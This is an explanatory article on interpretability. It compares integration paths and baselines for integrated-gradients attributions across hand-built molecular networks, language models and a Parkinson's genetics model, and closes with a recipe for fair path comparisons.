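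An attribution map can have little visual noise without explaining the classifier, since an edge detector draws clean outlines without using the classifier. Attributions can also be stable without depending on the model. Across five random seeds, the attributions from the path that Niwarthana and colleagues propose had an average rank correlation of 0.83, against 0.52 for the straight line, but a method that ignored the model would score a perfect 1. Their evaluation therefore includes a check that randomises the model's weights, after which the attributions should fall to chance level. A method that passes this check depends on the model, but its path may still be poorly chosen.

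### What masking tests measure

Masking tests come closer to faithfulness because they use the model's own output. However, the output can also change because the altered text is unfamiliar, which is why Sundararajan and colleagues preferred axioms. Removing tokens at random gives some idea of how much any removal matters. *Jacobian Scopes* replaces the top-ranked 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens and records the average drop in the log-probability of the correct next token. For the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, replacing random tokens in translation prompts with padding lowered the log-probability by 0.85. Replacing the tokens ranked highest by each of the five attribution methods lowered it by between 1.02 and 1.04, so random replacement produced more than four fifths of the drop.

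The replacement token can also favour a method that uses the same token as its baseline. On translation with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, integrated gradients from a zero baseline scored best when the test replaced tokens with zero vectors (1.34, against 1.20 for the next best method). When the test replaced them with padding instead, that method scored 0.42 and the best method scored 0.48.

Masking tests also favour methods that measure removal, such as Sequential Integrated Gradients. Axioms avoid these problems, but many paths satisfy the axioms, so choosing one still requires experiments, preferably ones in which the right answer is known.

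### Networks with a known answer

In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 graph neural networks, which pass messages between bonded atoms in a molecule. Each network detects one motif, a small group of atoms. They set the weights by hand, so they know which atoms each network needs. They tested each network on molecules containing its motif and on more than five million molecules without it, and found no errors.

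They then ran attribution methods on up to 10,000 molecules with the motif and 10,000 without it. For molecules with the motif, they measured the probability that a randomly chosen motif atom outranks a randomly chosen other atom. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5.

With an output that stays between 0 and 1, integrated gradients averaged 0.999. Gradient times input averaged 0.500, because the output is saturated at the real molecule and the gradient there is zero. Both methods measure from zero vectors, so the difference comes from using gradients along the rest of the line. When the network's last step instead took the maximum over atoms, both methods averaged 0.971. The maximum passes gradients to only one copy of the motif, so any other copies get no credit.

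#### A gradient spike near the end of the line

With the bounded output, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every tested molecule for 11 of the 14 motifs. It did so in 964 of 1,137 molecules for Pattern 4 and in 29 of 31 for Pattern 5.

Matuszek and colleagues traced one of the Pattern 4 failures to a carbon atom outside the motif, next to a nitrogen with four carbon neighbours. On the straight line, all atoms and bonds have strength α. A message is the product of the sender's, the receiver's and the bond's strengths, so each carbon sends the nitrogen a message of α³. One unit checks for four carbon neighbours by computing

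ReLU(4α³ − 3)

This unit turns on at α ≈ 0.91 and reaches 1 at the real molecule. While it is on, strengthening any of the four carbons raises its value, including the carbon outside the motif. The effect passes through the later layers, and the gradient for that carbon rises sharply at about α = 0.96 and peaks near 0.98. As a result, that carbon outranks two atoms in the motif.

Removing this carbon completely doesn't change the network's answer, because another unit responds to a nitrogen with three carbon neighbours. The network's answer depends on the carbon only when all the atoms are slightly faded, which never happens in a real molecule. More nodes along the path would measure the spike more accurately but wouldn't remove it, because the gradient there is real.

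A staircase path that adds whole atoms one at a time should avoid this error. Its corners are molecules with some atoms missing. Adding an atom outside the motif never completes the motif, so that atom's total is 0. But a single staircase gives all the credit to whichever motif atom it adds last. Averaging over all orders would spread the credit among the motif atoms.

Matuszek and colleagues did test an average over staircases, called Shapley Value Sampling, with 100 random orders:

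| Motif | Perfect rankings, straight line | Perfect rankings, 100 staircases |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 7,621 of 7,660 | 85 of 100 |
| Pattern 3 | 22 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Pattern 4 | 964 of 1,137 | 60 of 100 |
| Pattern 5 | 29 of 31 | 20 of 31 |
| Pattern 12 | 9,999 of 9,999 | 100 of 100 |

The staircases did worst on Pattern 3, which has the largest network. In a large motif, some atoms may never arrive last in 100 orders, so they score 0 and tie with the atoms outside the motif. Using more orders improved the results, especially for large motifs. The table compares the two methods at particular numbers of samples, so it doesn't show that the straight line is better than a full average over staircases.

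#### Same answers, different attributions

Matuszek and colleagues also rewrote the network for Pattern 12 to make integrated gradients fail. They added layers that combine signals from neighbouring atoms without changing the decision. The new network made no errors on a million molecules, but integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6 per cent of cases, compared with all 9,999 for the original network.

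This doesn't violate implementation invariance, because that axiom covers only networks that agree on every input, and these two differ on faded molecules. But it shows that scores can depend on behaviour that never appears on real inputs. Two language models could agree on every possible text and still get different scores, because the straight line passes through points that don't correspond to any text.

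On another of their networks, which has a more conventional design, integrated gradients fails in a way that no change of path can fix. The network detects fluorine together with a carbon–oxygen double bond, and represents oxygen by a vector of zeros. Switching on the oxygen input therefore doesn't change the output, so the slope for that input is zero everywhere and every path gives it a score of 0. Integrated gradients averaged 0.708 on this network, the same as gradient times input, and neither produced a perfect ranking for any of the 9,999 molecules.

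Matuszek and colleagues warn that hand-built networks can't show how common these failures are in trained ones, and advise against using the benchmark as a leaderboard. The known answer also can't always distinguish between paths, because it specifies which atoms matter but not how much credit each should get. For example, if one path gives two motif atoms 1/2 each and another gives them 1/3 and 2/3, both rankings are perfect.

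### Does the line from zero make language-model attributions worse?

*Jacobian Scopes* concludes that path integration worsens attributions for large language models and takes about 20 times as much computation as a single gradient. It bases this diagnosis on one prompt, the "Columbia" example described earlier, but also reports tests on six models. The models predict the last word of 1,000 story passages from LAMBADA, a dataset that requires long-range context, and 1,000 passages from German talks translated into English.

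The comparison with gradient times input is the most useful one here. Integrated gradients averages the gradients at 20 nodes on the line from zero, while gradient times input uses only the gradient at the last node. Both methods use the same baseline, multiply by the embedding, and score a token by the length of its vector of coordinate scores, so any difference comes from the other 19 nodes. The table gives the drop in log-probability for gradient times input first and integrated gradients second, and a larger drop is better.

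| Model | Stories, zeros | Translation, zeros | Stories, padding | Translation, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 1.28 / 1.19 | 1.04 / 1.04 | 1.61 / 1.36 | 1.46 / 1.27 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 1.12 / 0.69 | 0.77 / 0.61 | 1.32 / 0.77 | 1.02 / 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 1.72 / 1.71 | 1.35 / 1.36 | 2.06 / 2.06 | 2.09 / 2.08 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 1.39 / 1.39 | 1.11 / 1.12 | 1.81 / 1.80 | 1.80 / 1.80 |
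| Gemma 3, 1B | 1.56 / 0.69 | 1.36 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 1.03 / 1.02 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 1.70 / 1.50 | 1.17 / 1.34 | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.43 / 0.42 |

The extra nodes worsened the ranking for Llama in seven of eight comparisons and made no real difference for Qwen. For Gemma, they worsened it in three comparisons and improved it in one when the replacement token was zeros, and made almost no difference when it was padding. So the paper's conclusion holds for Llama but is too broad for Qwen and Gemma.

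#### How vector length can inflate the scores

The paper attributes the problem to the part of the line near zero, and using vector length may also contribute. Models in these three families rescale each token's vector to a standard size before the first attention layer, so that layer receives almost the same input whether the embedding is at full size or nearly zero.

A function of one token with two coordinates shows what can happen:

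F = x_1 / √(x_1² + x_2²)

On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), F stays at 0.707 once the path leaves zero, so there is no change to attribute. But the two slopes at the point (α, α) are 0.354/α and −0.354/α, and their magnitudes grow without limit as α approaches zero. The signed sum of the coordinate scores is 0 for any number of nodes, but the length, with nodes placed as in the paper, rises from 0.5 with one node to 1.80 with 20 and 2.94 with 200.

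Real models add a small constant to the divisor, which eventually stops the growth, and later layers also affect the result. But the example shows that the length can mostly measure behaviour near zero, even when the signed sum correctly finds no effect. Repeating the experiment with signed sums would show how much of Llama's loss comes from using lengths instead.

### Separating the path from the baseline

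If the loss remained with signed sums, either the zero baseline or the straight line could be responsible. Cui and Fan (2026) argue in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* that an attribution has no clear meaning unless its baseline is stated. They also point out that a neutral input need not produce a neutral output. An object detector still returns boxes and class scores for an entirely black image, so the attributions explain the change from those outputs rather than from zero.

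Their argument also matters for comparing paths. A path can change while its baseline stays fixed, but a new baseline always changes the path, because the path has to start somewhere else. Take F = x_1 × x_2 at the input (1, 1), and compare two baselines, (0, 0) and (0.5, 0). The output is 0 at both, so the total to divide is 1 in every case. The curved path moves x_1 at a constant rate and x_2 as t². The table gives the score of x_1:

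| | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Curved path | 1/3 | 1/6 |

A new method that used both the curve and the second baseline would lower the score from 1/2 to 1/6. Comparing only those two scores wouldn't show how much of the drop came from the curve. The effects of the curve and the baseline also don't add, because the curve lowers the score by 1/6 from the first baseline but by only 1/12 from the second.

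An experiment on language models needs the same four combinations of path and baseline. One baseline could be zero vectors and the other an ordinary text with the same number of tokens. If the straight line did well from the text but badly from zero, that would suggest that the baseline, rather than the path, caused the poor result. If another path did better than the straight line from both baselines, that would be evidence for that path. The best path may also depend on the baseline, as it did in Enguehard's tests with padding and the mask token.

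Every continuous path from the zero baseline starts in the region around it, so a different path can't avoid that region completely. If the problem arises there, changing the baseline is more promising than changing the path.

Cui and Fan also propose judging attributions by how closely they add up to the change in output, instead of by tests that remove features. This check can reveal numerical error but can't be used to choose a path, since every path satisfies completeness.

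### Paths through observed people

Niwarthana and colleagues compare paths for a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. A person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of each variant. The model has a learned embedding for each of these counts but none for fractional counts such as 1.3, so the points between valid inputs are clearly artificial.

Their path runs through the genotypes of real people:

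1. Link each person in the training data to the five others whose genotypes differ at the fewest variants.
2. Choose a healthy person as the baseline.
3. Find the shortest chain of links from the baseline to the person whose prediction needs explaining.
4. Join the embeddings along the chain with straight segments and integrate the gradients.
5. Repeat with several healthy people and average the scores.

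The points inside each segment still don't match any real person, but each segment is shorter than the direct line. The gradient's average size was 1.12 along this path, compared with 2.81 along the direct line, and it varied much less from step to step. The two paths ranked the variants quite differently, with a correlation of 0.41 and only 38 of the top 100 variants in common.

#### Two tests with opposite biases

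Niwarthana and colleagues removed and restored variants in two ways. The first resets each top-ranked variant separately, which favours methods that score variants one at a time. The second replaces the altered genotype with the nearest one in the data, which favours their own method. In each pair below, the deletion score comes first (lower is better) and the insertion score second (higher is better).

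| Method | Variants reset separately | Nearest observed genotype |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.48 / 0.51 | 0.47 / 0.52 |
| Straight lines from many observed baselines | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.56 |
| Discretized Integrated Gradients | 0.43 / 0.57 | 0.41 / 0.58 |
| Changing one variant at a time | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.38 / 0.61 |
| Shapley values with observed genotypes | 0.39 / 0.62 | 0.36 / 0.63 |
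| Path through observed people | 0.39 / 0.61 | 0.35 / 0.65 |

The new path beat the straight line on both tests, including the one biased against it. But it was no better than Shapley values on the first test, and changing one variant at a time did nearly as well without using any path.

Some of the improvement also seems to come from other parts of the method. When Niwarthana and colleagues dropped the requirement to pass through observed genotypes, the deletion score on the second test rose from 0.35 to 0.42, still below the straight line's 0.47. The second row of the table is a better control because it also averages over observed baselines, and against it the path's advantage on the second test shrinks from 0.12 to 0.08. The path may also use more computation. The average chain has 4.1 segments, so with the same number of steps per segment it would use about four times as many gradients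 as a single line.

Another difficulty is the rule that a variant must stay fixed if it is the same at both ends. On average, a person differs from the baseline at 612 variants and matches it at the other 1,042, so everyone on the chain would have to match at all 1,042. But even a person's nearest neighbour differs from them at 198 variants on average, and about 125 of these would fall among the 1,042 if they were spread evenly. With only 217 people in the study, hardly anyone should qualify, and the method would then fall back on the straight line. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 4.1 segments and such different rankings. If the experiments didn't enforce the rule, variants that never differed from the baseline could have received credit.

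#### Planted causes

Niwarthana and colleagues also built artificial datasets from real human DNA sequences. They chose 30 variants to cause a made-up disease, trained the model, and scored each method on how well it recovered those variants, where a perfect score is 1 and chance is 0.018.

| Effects and training size | Straight line | Path through observed people |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, 500 people | 0.44 | 0.45 |
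| Additive, 2,000 people | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Interacting, 200 people | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Interacting, 500 people | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Interacting, 2,000 people | 0.31 | 0.57 |

The additive rows are a control, because the path can't affect the scores when features don't interact. A large advantage there would have suggested a fault in the test, but the advantage appears only with interactions. This is the best evidence in the study for the new path, although we know only which variants affect the data, not which ones the model uses. A model trained on 200 people may have missed many of the planted variants, and a faithful method shouldn't credit a variant that the model doesn't use. Niwarthana and colleagues therefore warn against reading the rankings from their real cohort, which is about this size, as identifying individual causes.

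### A fair comparison

A comparison of two paths for a language model could avoid most of these problems as follows:

1. Check that the choice matters. If the two paths rank the words almost identically, masking tests can't choose between them.
2. Keep the model, the output F, the baseline and the way of combining coordinates the same. Then repeat the whole comparison with a second baseline.
3. Give both methods the same number of gradients, counting those used to search for a path. If one path has four segments with 50 nodes each, the straight line should get 200 nodes.
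4. Refine both paths without changing their course until each word's share of the total settles, not just until the completeness gap is small.
5. Use more than one metric. Masking tests should include a replacement that neither method uses as its baseline, with a random ranking and leave-one-out for reference. A network with known rules can show whether a path credits words that play no part in the decision.
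6. Choose settings such as the number of neighbours on separate data, and compare the methods text by text so that the uncertainty in the difference is clear.

Steps 3 and 4 can favour different methods. With equal budgets, the path that needs fewer nodes for an accurate sum may win, which matters when computing time is limited. Once both sums have converged, any remaining difference comes from the paths themselves. A study should report both results, because refining the sum made the ranking worse in the experiments on discretized paths.
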